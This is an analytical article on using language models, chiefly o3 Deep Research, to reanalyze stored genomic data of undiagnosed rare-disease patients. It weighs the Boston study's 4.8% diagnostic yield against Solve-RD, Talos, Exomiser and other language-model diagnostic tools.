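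The second part has better support. The review *Tissue-Resident Memory T Cells in Skin Diseases* reports that vitiligo patches contain immune cells that settle in the skin and can kill pigment cells. These immune cells may also explain why the patches tend to return in the same places after treatment ends. Immune cells use S1PR1 to leave tissues, so a faulty receptor might keep more of them in the skin.

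However, a faulty receptor might also keep immune cells from reaching the skin, because they use it to leave the lymph nodes. In one mouse experiment described in the review, skin regained its color after researchers blocked S1PR1 with a drug called FTY720 and removed some of the circulating immune cells. The drug was only part of the treatment, but the result shows that weakening this receptor doesn't necessarily make vitiligo worse. The effect may depend on which cells are involved and when.

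One patient also can't establish a link between a variant and vitiligo. Vitiligo affects roughly one person in 100 to 200, so a group of 376 patients would probably include at least one person with it by chance. Any such patient would also have some rare variants, and a search for links between those variants and vitiligo could easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation.

Brownstein discovered that the scientist who first isolated the *S1PR1* gene works in the building next to hers. When the team emailed him, he invited them over for four o'clock. They are now investigating together whether the variant causes vitiligo. Several kinds of evidence would help:

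- **The family.** If healthy relatives have the same variant, it probably isn't enough to cause vitiligo. If several relatives have vitiligo and all of them carry it, the case becomes stronger.
- **Other patients.** Unrelated people with both vitiligo and damaging *S1PR1* variants would be much better evidence than a single case.
- **Cells.** Researchers could put the altered receptor into immune cells and pigment cells, then test how the first move and how much pigment the second make.
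- **Animals.** Mice with the same 33 bases missing should lose pigment if the hypothesis is right.

Until then, the patient has no diagnosis from this finding. Brownstein told Spichak that she hopes the finding could eventually lead to a new treatment. Drugs that act on the receptor already exist, but doctors would first have to know whether the variant makes the receptor overactive or underactive.

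Someone had published the idea that *S1PR1* might be involved in vitiligo about 25 years earlier. The model connected that forgotten idea with a variant in a particular patient's DNA and proposed how the variant might act. This could save a researcher months of reading, even if the experiments show the hypothesis is wrong.

### What a diagnosis can change

Most genetic diagnoses do not lead to a cure. Beggs told the OpenAI panel that only a small subset of patients get a specific treatment. Care for muscle disease is mostly supportive, such as surgery to straighten a curved spine. But he said a diagnosis gives every patient a name for the disease, a community, some idea of what to expect, and information for planning a family.

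Stav Rones, the Manton Center research participant who spoke to the same panel, was misdiagnosed before he received the correct diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't say that he is one of the 18. He pointed out that people who don't know what they have may do things that harm them. He said it felt good to be with others who have the same disease, and Beggs added that the diagnosis lets Rones contact a company developing a drug for it. Such a company can usually recruit only patients whose faulty gene is known, so an undiagnosed patient may miss a trial that could help.

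For Rones, one of the biggest benefits was knowing what the disease would mean if he had children. That depends on the gene and on how the patient came to have the variant. The table gives the usual chance that a child inherits the variants in each situation above.

| Cause | Next child of the same parents | Patient's own children |
|---|---|---|
| *HSPB8*, *FOXP1* or 22q11.2, new in the patient | Very low | 1 in 2 |
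| The same, inherited from a parent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| *LAMA2*, one damaged copy from each parent | 1 in 4 | Very low, unless the partner is also a carrier |
| *SRPK3* from the mother and *TTN* from either parent, in a male patient | 1 in 4 for a son | Very low for a son; 1 in 2 for a daughter |

People who inherit a variant don't always fall ill. Zhou and colleagues note that some people with *HSPB8* frameshifts have no symptoms, and most of the women with both the *SRPK3* and *TTN* variants in the 2024 study were well. Still, knowing the causal variant lets parents ask for a test for it during pregnancy, or use in vitro fertilization and have the embryos tested before one is transferred to the womb.

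Living relatives may benefit too. In the *SRPK3* families, people with only the *TTN* variant had normal muscles, but some developed heart disease. A boy's diagnosis could therefore give his father or aunt a reason to have a heart scan.

Beggs described another family in which the center, while looking for the cause of a child's illness, found a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The child had inherited it from the mother, a nurse whose own mother, sister and aunt had all had breast cancer. Nobody in the family had realized that the cause was genetic. The variant was unrelated to the child's symptoms, but the mother could now have more frequent screening.

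Some of the benefits are practical. Spichak describes Antony, a boy in Canada who was diagnosed at age 10 with Chung-Jansen syndrome, an extremely rare disorder. A different program, which scans health records for children who may need genetic testing, had flagged his case. Tests showed that his mother and brothers had the same condition. A genetic counselor on the project said the biggest change for the family was access to help at school that they couldn't get before.

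How many of the 18 patients gained anything of this kind is unknown, because the study didn't measure changes in care.

### When the child has died

Two of the diagnoses explained the sudden deaths of children. OpenAI doesn't name the genes or diseases, so it is unclear what these results meant for the two families. In general, a diagnosis after a death matters most for the parents and any siblings.

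Suppose a three-year-old boy dies in his sleep and the first investigation finds nothing. His parents have a six-year-old daughter and would like another child. Years later, a reanalysis finds that he had a pathogenic variant in a gene that controls the heartbeat. One damaged copy of this gene can cause a fatal heart rhythm. A laboratory then tests the parents for the variant.

If the father has the same variant, he is at risk too, and there is a 1 in 2 chance that his daughter inherited it. Doctors can offer both of them heart tests, drugs that steady the heart's rhythm and, in some cases, an implanted defibrillator. If the daughter doesn't have the variant, she can stop the heart checks that many families continue for years after an unexplained death.

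If neither parent has the variant, it was almost certainly new in the boy, and the risk to his sister and to a future child is very low. The parents also learn that nothing they did or failed to notice caused his condition, which may matter to them as much as the medical information.

These decisions are safe only if the variant caused the death. If the family relied on a variant of uncertain significance, a negative test might lead the daughter to stop her heart checks even though she had inherited the real cause. The study's strict standard for a diagnosis therefore matters especially when healthy relatives will act on the result.

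## How does a yield of 4.8% compare with reanalysis done without a language model?

All 376 cases in the Boston study went through the same process, with no comparison group that got an ordinary reanalysis. Some of the 18 diagnoses may therefore have been possible without the model, because new research and database entries had made some old cases solvable with any tool. The best guide to how many is the yield other groups have had when reanalyzing other patients' cases without a language model.

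*Recommendations for next generation sequencing data reanalysis of unsolved cases*, by Dai, Honda and colleagues, combined the results of 29 such studies. On average, reanalysis gave a diagnosis to 10% of the patients whose first analysis had failed (95% confidence interval 6–13%), typically about two years later, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*. A yield of 4.8% looks poor by comparison. OpenAI says that heavily reviewed cases usually give single-digit gains, and that higher yields tend to come from studies with new cases or with well-known disorders that only lack genetic confirmation. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model did better than reanalysis without one would have.

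### What specialists find when they look again

The most useful comparison is Solve-RD, a European project with over 300 clinicians and researchers. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert et al., 2025) reports on 6,004 families whose local experts had found no diagnosis. The project ran the old data through updated software, searched for variants in lists of known disease genes, and sent about nine variants per patient to specialists. Their review took an average of 43 minutes per patient and led to a diagnosis in 506 families (8.4%), or about eight and a half hours of expert time per diagnosis.

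Local teams kept working on the same families and diagnosed another 249, bringing the total share diagnosed to 12.6%. Laurie and colleagues could check 147 of these diagnoses, and the systematic reanalysis would have made 114 of them. If the reanalysis had been the only effort, its yield would have been at least 10.3%.

The project also examined why earlier analysts had missed 461 small variants that turned out to cause disease:

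| Why earlier analysts missed the variant | Variants |
|---|---|
| Researchers had not yet linked the gene to disease | 67 |
| ClinVar's entry was new or had changed | 117 |
| ClinVar already said pathogenic, but the symptoms seemed a poor fit | 70 |
| ClinVar had no entry, and the project's experts classified the variant themselves | 207 |

Besides applying new knowledge, reanalysis can find variants that older software missed. One girl had suspected Rett syndrome, which affects brain development. In 2014, analysts looked specifically at *MECP2*, the gene responsible, and found nothing. Almost eight years later, Solve-RD reanalyzed the same data and found a damaging de novo variant in that gene. Cells can read *MECP2* in more than one way. The old software had used a version in which the variant fell in a noncoding stretch, but in the version the brain uses, the variant cuts the protein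 short.

*Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes*, a Korean study of neurodevelopmental disease, found the same pattern. Reanalysis added diagnoses for 33 of 553 patients (5.9%). The earlier software had missed the variant in 25 of the 33, and only eight diagnoses depended on a newly recorded disease gene.

Yields can be much higher when patients have waited longer or had less testing. In *A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, Fung, Yu and colleagues (2020) diagnosed 12 of 46 patients (26%) in Hong Kong about three years after the first analysis. In *Reanalysis of exome negative patients with rare disease*, a Dutch team followed up 103 children with neurological disease after five years, and 32 (31%) got a diagnosis. But nine of those diagnoses came from sequencing patients again.

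### Programs that shorten the list

Specialists can't spend 43 minutes on every stored genome each year, so several groups have automated most of the work without a language model. Microsoft's *Talos* describes a free program of the same name that the company developed with Australian and American research groups. The program checks a patient's stored variants against ClinVar and a regularly updated list of disease genes. It then applies inheritance rules and gives specialists only the few variants most likely to support a diagnosis.

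The developers ran it on 4,735 people in Australia whose earlier tests had found no answer. It led to 241 diagnoses, a yield of 5.1%, and accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Both the yield and the standard of proof are very close to those of the Boston study. Of the diagnoses, 32% came from newly discovered disease genes, 22% from new evidence about a variant, and the other 45% from better filtering and analysis.

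*Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* reports that Talos also recovered 90% of known diagnoses in trios while returning an average of 1.3 variants per case. The language model got 86% of its mixed and neuromuscular cases right in both runs, though on different patients and under a different rule.

Exomiser, an older program, ranks variants partly by how well the gene's known disease matches the patient's symptoms. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) adapted it for reanalysis. In the large British 100,000 Genomes Project, this approach returned about 1.6 variants per patient. Its yield was similar to the 2% that Rockowitz and colleagues report from their pilot at Boston Children's.

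That pilot is the closest comparison by location. A neural network, trained on variants that laboratories had previously reported, scored the filtered variants of 2,144 patients and flagged 310 variants. Two rounds of expert review cut these to 45 variants in 42 patients, and the patients' doctors thought 33 of the 42 very probably had the right diagnosis. Reviewing the variants and writing the reports took about 43 hours, or just over a minute per patient screened.

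The table compares these programs with the Boston study and adds two others. An earlier phase of Solve-RD, described in *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data*, looked only for rare variants already known to be pathogenic. Halfmeyer, Bartolomaeus and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Cohort-Wide Re-Analysis of Exome Data in 1000 Individuals*, applied very strict filters to neurodevelopmental cases in Leipzig.

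| Method | Patients or families | Variants to review per patient | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 376 | Usually 2–6 | 18 | 4.8% |
| Solve-RD, full reanalysis | 6,004 | About 9 | 506 | 8.4% |
| Solve-RD, known variants only | 4,411 | 1.45 | 120 | 2.7% |
| Talos | 4,735 | 1.3 (trios in the validation test) | 241 | 5.1% |
| Boston Children's pilot | 2,144 | 0.14 | 33 probable | 1.5% |
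| Leipzig | 1,040, some already solved | 0.77 | 7 | 0.8% of the unsolved |

Programs that returned fewer variants generally found fewer diagnoses. The language model gave reviewers more to read than most of the automated programs, but less than Solve-RD's full reanalysis. Its reviewers had roughly 40 to 125 candidates to consider per diagnosis, compared with about 107 in Solve-RD. Each of the model's candidates came with an argument and citations, which may have made it quicker to judge or given the reviewer more to check.

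Even a list of about ten variants can be a big improvement on ordinary practice. In *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, software gave analysts a median of 11 variants per child, compared with 121 from the same laboratory's manual method.

### Why the yields can't be compared directly

Yield depends heavily on how many times people have already searched the same data. Suppose 1,000 unsolved cases contain 100 answers that experts could find, and each reanalysis finds half of those remaining. The first finds 50, a yield of 5%. The second finds 25 among the 950 cases left, a yield of 2.6%, even though the method is just as good. In practice, 92% of the diagnoses Talos made over 29 monthly runs came the first time it processed a group of patients, and later runs produced about one new variant per 200 cases.

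Experts had already reviewed many of the Boston cases extensively, which should lower the yield. But many of the center's unsolved cases had waited years for another review, which should raise it. OpenAI doesn't report the average time since the last review, so it's hard to know which effect was larger.

The hospital's pilot suggests that the age of the data can greatly affect the yield. It found candidates in 22 of 505 patients (4.4%) whose data came from a laboratory that closed in 2017, and in 20 of the other 1,639 (1.2%). Part of the gap may exist because some of the older laboratory's patients had already been diagnosed, and the team didn't have usable copies of that laboratory's reports.

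The studies also used different data. Most Boston cases included data from both parents, compared with 22% of the Solve-RD families, and most Talos patients had no relatives' data. Having both parents' data should have made the Boston cases easier to interpret. Talos had a higher yield from genomes (6.1%) than from exomes (4.8%), and 94.5% of the Solve-RD participants had only exome data. But Solve-RD searched systematically for large deletions, repeat expansions and other variants that the Boston study did not. Without the 87 families diagnosed that way, Solve-RD's yield would have been 7.0%.

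Yield also varies by type of disease. Solve-RD's was 10.7% for neurological diseases but 2.8% for inherited cancer risk. None of the programs in the table reports a separate yield for sudden unexplained deaths, which made up more than half of the Boston cases.

The definition of a diagnosis can change a result even more. At Boston Children's, doctors thought 33 pilot patients very probably had an answer. When Rockowitz and colleagues wrote their paper, only one of them had received a laboratory report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and 15 other cases were still in progress. Under the language-model study's definition, the pilot's yield at that point was one in 2,144.

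An earlier reanalysis by Schmitz-Abe and colleagues, some of them from the Manton Center, shows the same problem. Brownstein and colleagues list its yield as 24 of 75 cases, or 32%. Six of the 24 involved known disease genes, and the rest were candidates that needed more evidence. Counting only those six gives a yield of 8%.

A percentage also depends on which families it is a share of. In the study of 744 families by Wojcik and colleagues, 61 families needed genome sequencing to get a diagnosis. That is 8% of all the families and 28% of the 218 that got a diagnosis. The other 157 diagnoses don't measure reanalysis alone, because some of the 744 families had never had exome sequencing.

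Similarly, the 12 new diagnoses in Hong Kong were 26% of the patients reanalyzed but 12% of the original group. The Pathologist's *Rare Disease Reanalysis Ended Our 5-Year Wait* (2025) reports that a program of regular exome reanalysis turned 4% of negative results positive. Its counts suggest that the 4% is a share of all patients tested, and that the figure for those without a positive result was about 5%.

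### Sequencing again

Some answers are missing from the stored data or very hard to detect in it, so another option is to collect new data. *Long-read genome sequencing and variant reanalysis increase diagnostic yield in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) reports long-read sequencing of 96 patients whose short-read tests had found nothing. Sixteen (16.7%) had a new finding that was at least potentially relevant, and in eight or nine of them the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

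In nine of the 16, the short-read data had already shown the variant correctly, but its interpretation had since changed. The other seven needed the long reads. Their variants included extra or missing stretches of DNA, expanded repeats and a flipped segment. Once the researchers knew where to look, they could see traces of all seven in the short-read data. More than half of the benefit therefore came from reinterpretation, even though the study was designed to test a new sequencing method.

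Results vary widely among small studies of long-read sequencing. Brownstein and colleagues cite one that found the cause in 11 of 41 families (27%) and another that diagnosed one of 30 patients (3.3%).

Their own study at the Manton Center combined long reads with RNA sequencing and several other tests. A team of specialists met weekly for a year to discuss six families that earlier tests had left undiagnosed, and it solved three of the cases. With so few families, the true success rate could be from 19% to 81%.

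The cases show what each kind of data can add. Reanalysis of existing data solved the *RNU4-2* case, while RNA from muscle was crucial to the *KLHL40* diagnosis. In a 20-year-old man with a muscle disease, long reads mapped a deletion of about 119,000 bases in *TTN* that exome sequencing had missed, and showed that it was on the copy he inherited from his father.

Long reads also revealed a small deletion in *ZEB2* in two brothers aged 52 and 48. It was already in their short-read data, but the team still counted it only as a strong candidate. In another family, the long reads suggested a deletion that a different test ruled out.

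RNA testing also has limits, because cells in different tissues use different genes. Two sisters had died as newborns with heart disease, and the team suspected that a variant deep inside a gene disrupted how cells process its RNA. Stored heart tissue didn't show this effect. The variant might still have that effect in another tissue, so the family has a likely explanation but no diagnosis.

These methods are best seen as additions to a language model. A model that reads a table of small variants will rarely find a deletion that the table omits, although this happened in the chromosome 22 case. Searching stored data is much cheaper than sequencing new samples, so it makes sense to reanalyze first and sequence again if that fails.

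### How many of the 18 diagnoses needed the model?

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which almost certainly did not depend on the model. The clinicians who first made them may have had newer tests or fuller records, but there is no sign that they used this model. The other 11 diagnoses might have depended on it.

Solve-RD allows a rough estimate for two of the four groups. It diagnosed 8.5% of families with neurodevelopmental disorders or malformations and 6.3% of those with neuromuscular disease. At those rates, the 100 neurodevelopmental and 61 neuromuscular cases in Boston would have produced about 12 diagnoses. The Boston study found 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Talos had a lower yield for neurodevelopmental disease, 5–6%, so it might have found five or six diagnoses where the Boston study found ten.

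These estimates assume that the patients were equally hard to diagnose, which is doubtful. An ordinary reanalysis would have found fewer answers in the Boston cases if they had been through more rounds of expert review, and more if they had been waiting longer. The fewer it would have found, the more the model contributed to the yield.

A careful reanalysis without a language model would probably have found at least half of the 18 diagnoses, and perhaps nearly all. On that estimate, the model contributed between 0 and 2.4 of the 4.8 percentage points. This is a judgement based on imperfect comparisons, and a direct test could overturn it.

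Two methods with the same yield may also diagnose different patients. When Talos's developers compared it with Exomiser, the programs were about equally sensitive if reviewers read everything that Exomiser returned, but each found variants that the other missed. A language model could likewise help with a few unusual cases even if it solved no more cases overall. The inferred chromosome 22 deletion is the best example, and the pair of variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3* may be another.

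The model may also have made possible a reanalysis that nobody had time to do by hand. The other programs save time too, so this isn't a reason to prefer the model to them. Microsoft says that preparing 1,000 genomes for Talos costs about $11 and that each monthly run costs a few cents per group of patients.

### A test that would separate the two

OpenAI itself calls for studies that compare the method with standard practice. A useful first version wouldn't need new patients, because the team could apply other methods to the same 376 cases:

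1. Run Talos or Exomiser on the stored variants, using only the databases and papers that were available when the model did its search.
2. Give the same packets to specialists who haven't seen the model's reports, with a fixed time for each case.
3. Combine all the candidates in one format and hide which method suggested each one.
4. Have reviewers judge them by the same rules, record how long each takes, and send the good ones to a laboratory.
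5. Count the diagnoses that each method found alone, as well as its total.

Hiding the source matters because a reviewer who trusts the model may give its suggestions more attention. In the actual study, the reviewers could see the model's confidence scores.

Using the same cases for every method removes the differences in age, disease and earlier testing that distort the comparisons above, but 376 cases might be too few to tell which method is better. Suppose in 400 cases the model finds 20 diagnoses and Talos finds 16, with 12 in common. The model then finds eight that Talos misses, and Talos finds four that the model misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 39% of the time. With 1,600 cases and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 16, and one at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

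The smaller test would still help a hospital decide what to do. In the invented example, the two methods together solve 24 of the 400 cases, four more than the model does alone.

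## What do other studies of language models in rare disease show?

Many research groups have tested language models on rare diseases, but most used patients whose diagnosis was already known. Some models had to name a disease from a patient's symptoms, while others ranked genes or gathered papers for an analyst. One randomized trial tested whether a model made doctors more accurate. The Boston study combined several of these tasks, so its results can't be fairly compared with any single score from another study.

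### Naming a disease from symptoms alone

In 2025, older software was still clearly better than language models at diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Each prompt listed the patient's age, sex and symptoms but no genetic data. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, put the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, the older software, did so in 35.5% using symptoms alone. The right diagnosis was among o1-preview's first ten answers in 36.8% of cases and among Exomiser's in 58.5%.

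Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, so they weren't neutral. But software scored each answer by matching it to a standard list of diseases, which left little room for favoritism. Human judges can be inconsistent; in an earlier study of 80 published cases, two judges gave the same score only 66% of the time.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the version of o1-preview dates from September 2024 and none of the seven models searched the literature. The other general models were o1-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three medical models (Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and Medfound-176B) did worse than the general ones.

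A newer model has since scored higher than Exomiser on the same cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained RaDaR, a fairly small model, on about 49,000 real case reports and 105,000 synthetic ones. Its first five answers included the right diagnosis in 48.2% of the cases, the highest score in their comparison. This isn't comparable with o1-preview's 23.6%, which counts only the first answer. RaDaR's lead over Exomiser is probably small, because Exomiser's first three answers already included the right diagnosis 46.3% of the time in the 2025 test.

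Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases and found that language models ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.3% of them (95% confidence interval 35–52%). Systems with added literature retrieval, special training or similar help averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models used alone.

But the choice of test cases mattered even more. The average was 52.0% on a collection called RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which supplied the cases for the 2025 benchmark. More than half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% of those in RareBench. The pooled 43.3% therefore depends heavily on which collections researchers used.

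Special training can also fail on diseases that weren't in the training data. One specially trained model in the review got 47.6% right for diseases in its training data and 7.0% for others. A model without that training did better on those other diseases (13.8%) because it could look things up. This supports Boston's choice of a general model that searches, since a patient still undiagnosed after years of tests may well have a disease that few people have described.

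Nguyen and colleagues rated every result they pooled as at high risk of bias. The most common reason was possible leakage, which is also a concern for the Boston tests on solved cases. No outside group had repeated any of the studies, and no study had followed new patients.

### CaBot and the 72 referral letters

CaBot, developed mainly at Harvard, works more like the Boston method. It lets a reasoning model search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers up to 25 times per case. In a separate test with o3, CaBot found the right source for a medical claim 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 without the search tool.

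*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested CaBot, running on the newer GPT-5.4, on 72 letters from doctors referring patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US government research program for people who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. CaBot was given only the letters, not the patients' DNA data.

The headline result, 69%, is how often CaBot named the right broad category of disease. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 of the 72 cases (64%). For most of these patients, nobody knows whether the diagnosis used as the correct answer is actually correct. Only 26 had a diagnosis from the UDN's own evaluation, and CaBot named 13 of those. The other 46 had a diagnosis that UDN staff had suggested after reading the records, so a match means only that CaBot and the staff agreed.

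Some of the letters apparently mentioned the answer, perhaps as one possibility among several. For 26 letters that did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%). With so few letters, the true rate could be from 14% to 52%. Still, 31% is a better guide to the system's ability than 69%, and it is impressive for patients whose own doctors were stuck.

### How much the symptom codes leave out

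DeepRare can work from symptoms alone or from symptoms and DNA data. It divides the job among several agents, language-model programs with separate tasks. They look up similar past cases and other evidence, then produce a ranked list of diseases with reasons. A case takes about 5 to 10 minutes, about as long as a run of o3 Deep Research. In one comparison that Nguyen and colleagues cite, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases from HPO terms alone and 69.1% with exome data added.

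DeepRare did much worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on patient records from three Chinese hospitals. The table shows how often the first five answers included the right diagnosis.

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR with full notes | RaDaR with symptom terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

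RaDaR's lead nearly disappears when it also works from symptom terms, and DeepRare does slightly better at two of the hospitals. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in the information the systems received. Turning notes into a list of terms can introduce errors and lose details such as the order in which symptoms appeared. The comparison was also a little unfair to DeepRare, because one of its outside tools was offline and the researchers had only part of its library of past cases.

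In Boston, every packet had HPO terms but only some had a clinician's notes. If o3 has the same weakness, the patients without notes were at a disadvantage. But Boston's terms were carefully curated, while the Chinese test extracted them with software.

### Why conventional software goes first

A patient typically has variants in 800 to 1,500 genes. In *LA-MARRVEL*, Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain that a prompt can't hold useful information about all of them. Longer lists also contain more wrong genes that look plausible. In the group's earlier work, language models favored well-studied genes and changed their rankings when the genes came in a different order.

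Conventional programs don't have these problems, and they give the same answer every time. Most systems therefore use one to shorten the list, then have the language model compare the remaining candidates.

LA-MARRVEL starts with AI-MARRVEL, an older program that ranks a patient's genes. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then receives the top 100 genes, the patient's symptoms, and facts about each gene, its variants and the diseases linked to it. The model ranks the genes ten times, and a voting rule combines the ten lists.

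The voting rule compares the genes in pairs. Suppose four lists have the order A, B, C, three have B, C, A, and three have C, A, B. Gene A ranks above B on seven lists, B above C on seven, and C above A on six. These results form a cycle, so the rule keeps the two strongest and drops the weakest, which gives the final order A, B, C. Combining the lists this way makes an unlucky run less harmful. In tests, the combined list was consistently better than the list from a single run.

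LA-MARRVEL ranked the correct gene first in about 78% of solved cases, compared with about 50% for Exomiser and 12–15% for a language model prompted on its own. The descriptions of symptoms mattered most, and results fell sharply without them. Disease names were a poor substitute, because a model can infer little from a name like "Stormorken syndrome" but can compare the syndrome's features, such as short stature, muscle disease and nosebleeds, with the patient's.

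RareCollab goes further and splits up the reasoning as well. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RareCollab*, describe three steps:

1. Conventional software picks candidates from the patient's DNA and, where available, RNA. This leaves about 44 genes per patient.
2. A small language model, running on the researchers' own computers, judges four kinds of evidence separately: the fit with the symptoms, the ClinVar record, computer predictions of damage, and the RNA. For each one it chooses from a short list of labels, such as "weak" or "strong".
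3. A scoring formula combines the labels and ranks the candidates.

The researchers applied RareCollab to 890 patients, 390 with a known diagnosis and 500 without. The main test used 119 solved cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network that had both DNA and RNA data. RareCollab ranked the right gene first in 62% of these cases and in the top ten in 94%. RNA data helped in 42 of the 119. In one patient, a variant deep inside a gene disrupted how cells processed its RNA. RareCollab ranked the patient's two disease-causing variants first and second, while Exomiser ranked the gene 19th.

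*aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Tübingen in Germany, gives the language model an even smaller role. The system uses conventional methods to make three rankings of a patient's variants. GPT-4o sees the top ten from each ranking, picks three and explains why. Another program then merges all the rankings.

| System | What the language model sees | Result on solved cases |
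|---|---|---|
| LA-MARRVEL | 100 genes | Right gene first in about 78% |
| RareCollab | About 44 genes | Right gene first in 62%, top ten in 94% |
| aiDIVA, older cases | Ten variants from each of three rankings | Right variant in top three in 97.4% |
| aiDIVA, newer cases | The same | Right variant in top three in 93.3% |

The percentages come from different patients and measure different things, so they don't show which system is best. The LA-MARRVEL and RareCollab results are also not independent evidence, because the same research center in Houston developed both systems and tested them on patients from the same three sources.

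The newer aiDIVA cases are the best protected against leakage. These 1,014 patients were diagnosed after GPT-4o's training, and their variants were not yet in two major databases when the system was built. The small drop from 97.4% to 93.3% suggests that leakage wasn't the main reason for the good results. RareCollab depended more on earlier records. Without evidence about previously documented variants, it ranked the right gene first 39% of the time, down from 62%.

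Filtering first can also remove the right gene. That step caused about half of RareCollab's failures to rank the right gene in its top ten. The test was somewhat easy in this respect, because the researchers excluded patients whose variant their software had not detected at all.

### Does the Boston method break this rule?

The Boston team filtered much less strictly, leaving perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 variants, yet its model got most of the solved cases right. This seems to conflict with the 12–15% figure for a language model prompted on its own.

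It also seems to conflict with a test of RareCollab's small model. When Qi and colleagues gave that model all the evidence at once, as the Boston team did with o3, it ranked the right gene first in 14% of cases. It did so in 12% of cases with the symptoms alone, so the extra evidence barely helped.

The conflict may have more to do with the models than with the method. RareCollab's model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and in that test it scored each gene without seeing the others. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 33% when given the symptoms and the list of candidate genes. The Boston model could search for papers on any gene that looked promising, and the table it was given already contained the ClinVar labels and predictions from conventional software. Nobody has run o3 Deep Research and these systems on the same patients, so this explanation is untested.

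A study by Google DeepMind and Stanford suggests that the conventional scores matter even for a large model. In *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models*, Tu, Saab and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank candidate genes for six patients with rare diseases. Given only the genes and symptoms, the model never ranked the right gene first, and for two patients it ranked the right gene 25th and 39th. When also given a standard score for how damaging each variant is, it ranked the right gene first or second for five of the six.

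### When the language model makes things worse

A language model can do well on average and still make some correct results worse. LA-MARRVEL's conventional program had already ranked the right gene first in 229 cases, and the language model moved it down in 20 of them (9%).

With the first version of aiDIVA's prompt, GPT-4o improved some rankings and worsened others. In 362 harder cases, the conventional ranking had placed the right variant between fourth and tenth, and GPT-4o moved its gene into the top three in 299. In 2,528 easier cases, the variant was already in the top three, and GPT-4o left its gene out of its own top three in 193. The model helped in more cases than it hurt, and a better prompt recovered some of the losses.

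Running the model again catches only some of these errors, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right. Boceck and colleagues ran each of 200 cases five times. GPT-4o missed the right gene in all five runs for 13% of the harder cases and gave mixed results for 5%.

The explanations can also be wrong or strained. In one case, LA-MARRVEL correctly moved the gene *CHD8* from 13th place to first. But its explanation relied partly on the disease causing a pointed chin, described as "opposite but related" to the patient's short chin. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would miss this weakness.

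Tu and colleagues also found that follow-up can rule out a plausible gene. Their method suggested a gene for 19 of 20 patients with hearing loss, after software had cut each patient's list to about 400 genes. Specialists fully or tentatively agreed with most of the suggestions, but follow-up, including tests on relatives, ruled out three of them. In several patients, Gemini had ranked the suggested gene below 40th, and the researchers chose it largely because the variant looked damaging.

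### Reading papers for an analyst

Microsoft's Evidence Aggregator gathers published evidence about a gene but doesn't try to diagnose patients. An analyst enters the gene, and the tool finds papers about patients with variants in it. A language model then fills in a table with each patient's variant, symptoms and pattern of inheritance.

Finding the relevant papers on a gene is tedious for a person. In *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025), experts checked about 4,400 papers on 45 genes, and only one in 11 was relevant. In the final test, the study's tool found 97% of the relevant papers it could access, but only 78% of the correct matches between variants and patients. The experts made mistakes too. When they reviewed 470 disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool, they chose the tool's answer in half of them.

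The tool can read only papers whose licenses allow it. That was 133 of the 392 relevant papers, so an analyst who relied on the tool alone would miss most of the evidence.

Eight analysts then reviewed unsolved cases for an hour without the tool and, on a later day, for an hour with it. The average time per case fell 34%, from 27.2 to 17.9 minutes, and the analysts read more papers. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the session with the tool was always second. Two of the eight analysts also co-wrote the paper. The study did not measure whether the analysts found the right answers.

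The Boston study has no comparable figure, because the team didn't time its reviewers.

### The randomized trial

Chen and colleagues ran the only randomized trial among these studies. They recruited 84 doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals, and 76 finished. Each doctor diagnosed five rare-disease cases from written records that stopped before any decisive test. They first worked unaided, then tried the same cases again. On the second attempt, both groups could search the internet. One group could also use RaDaR, while the other could not use any language model.

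| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

The gain of 21 percentage points is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 11–32 points). Because the researchers assigned doctors to the groups at random, this is better evidence of a benefit than a before-and-after comparison would be. The doctors with RaDaR also took no longer than those without it.

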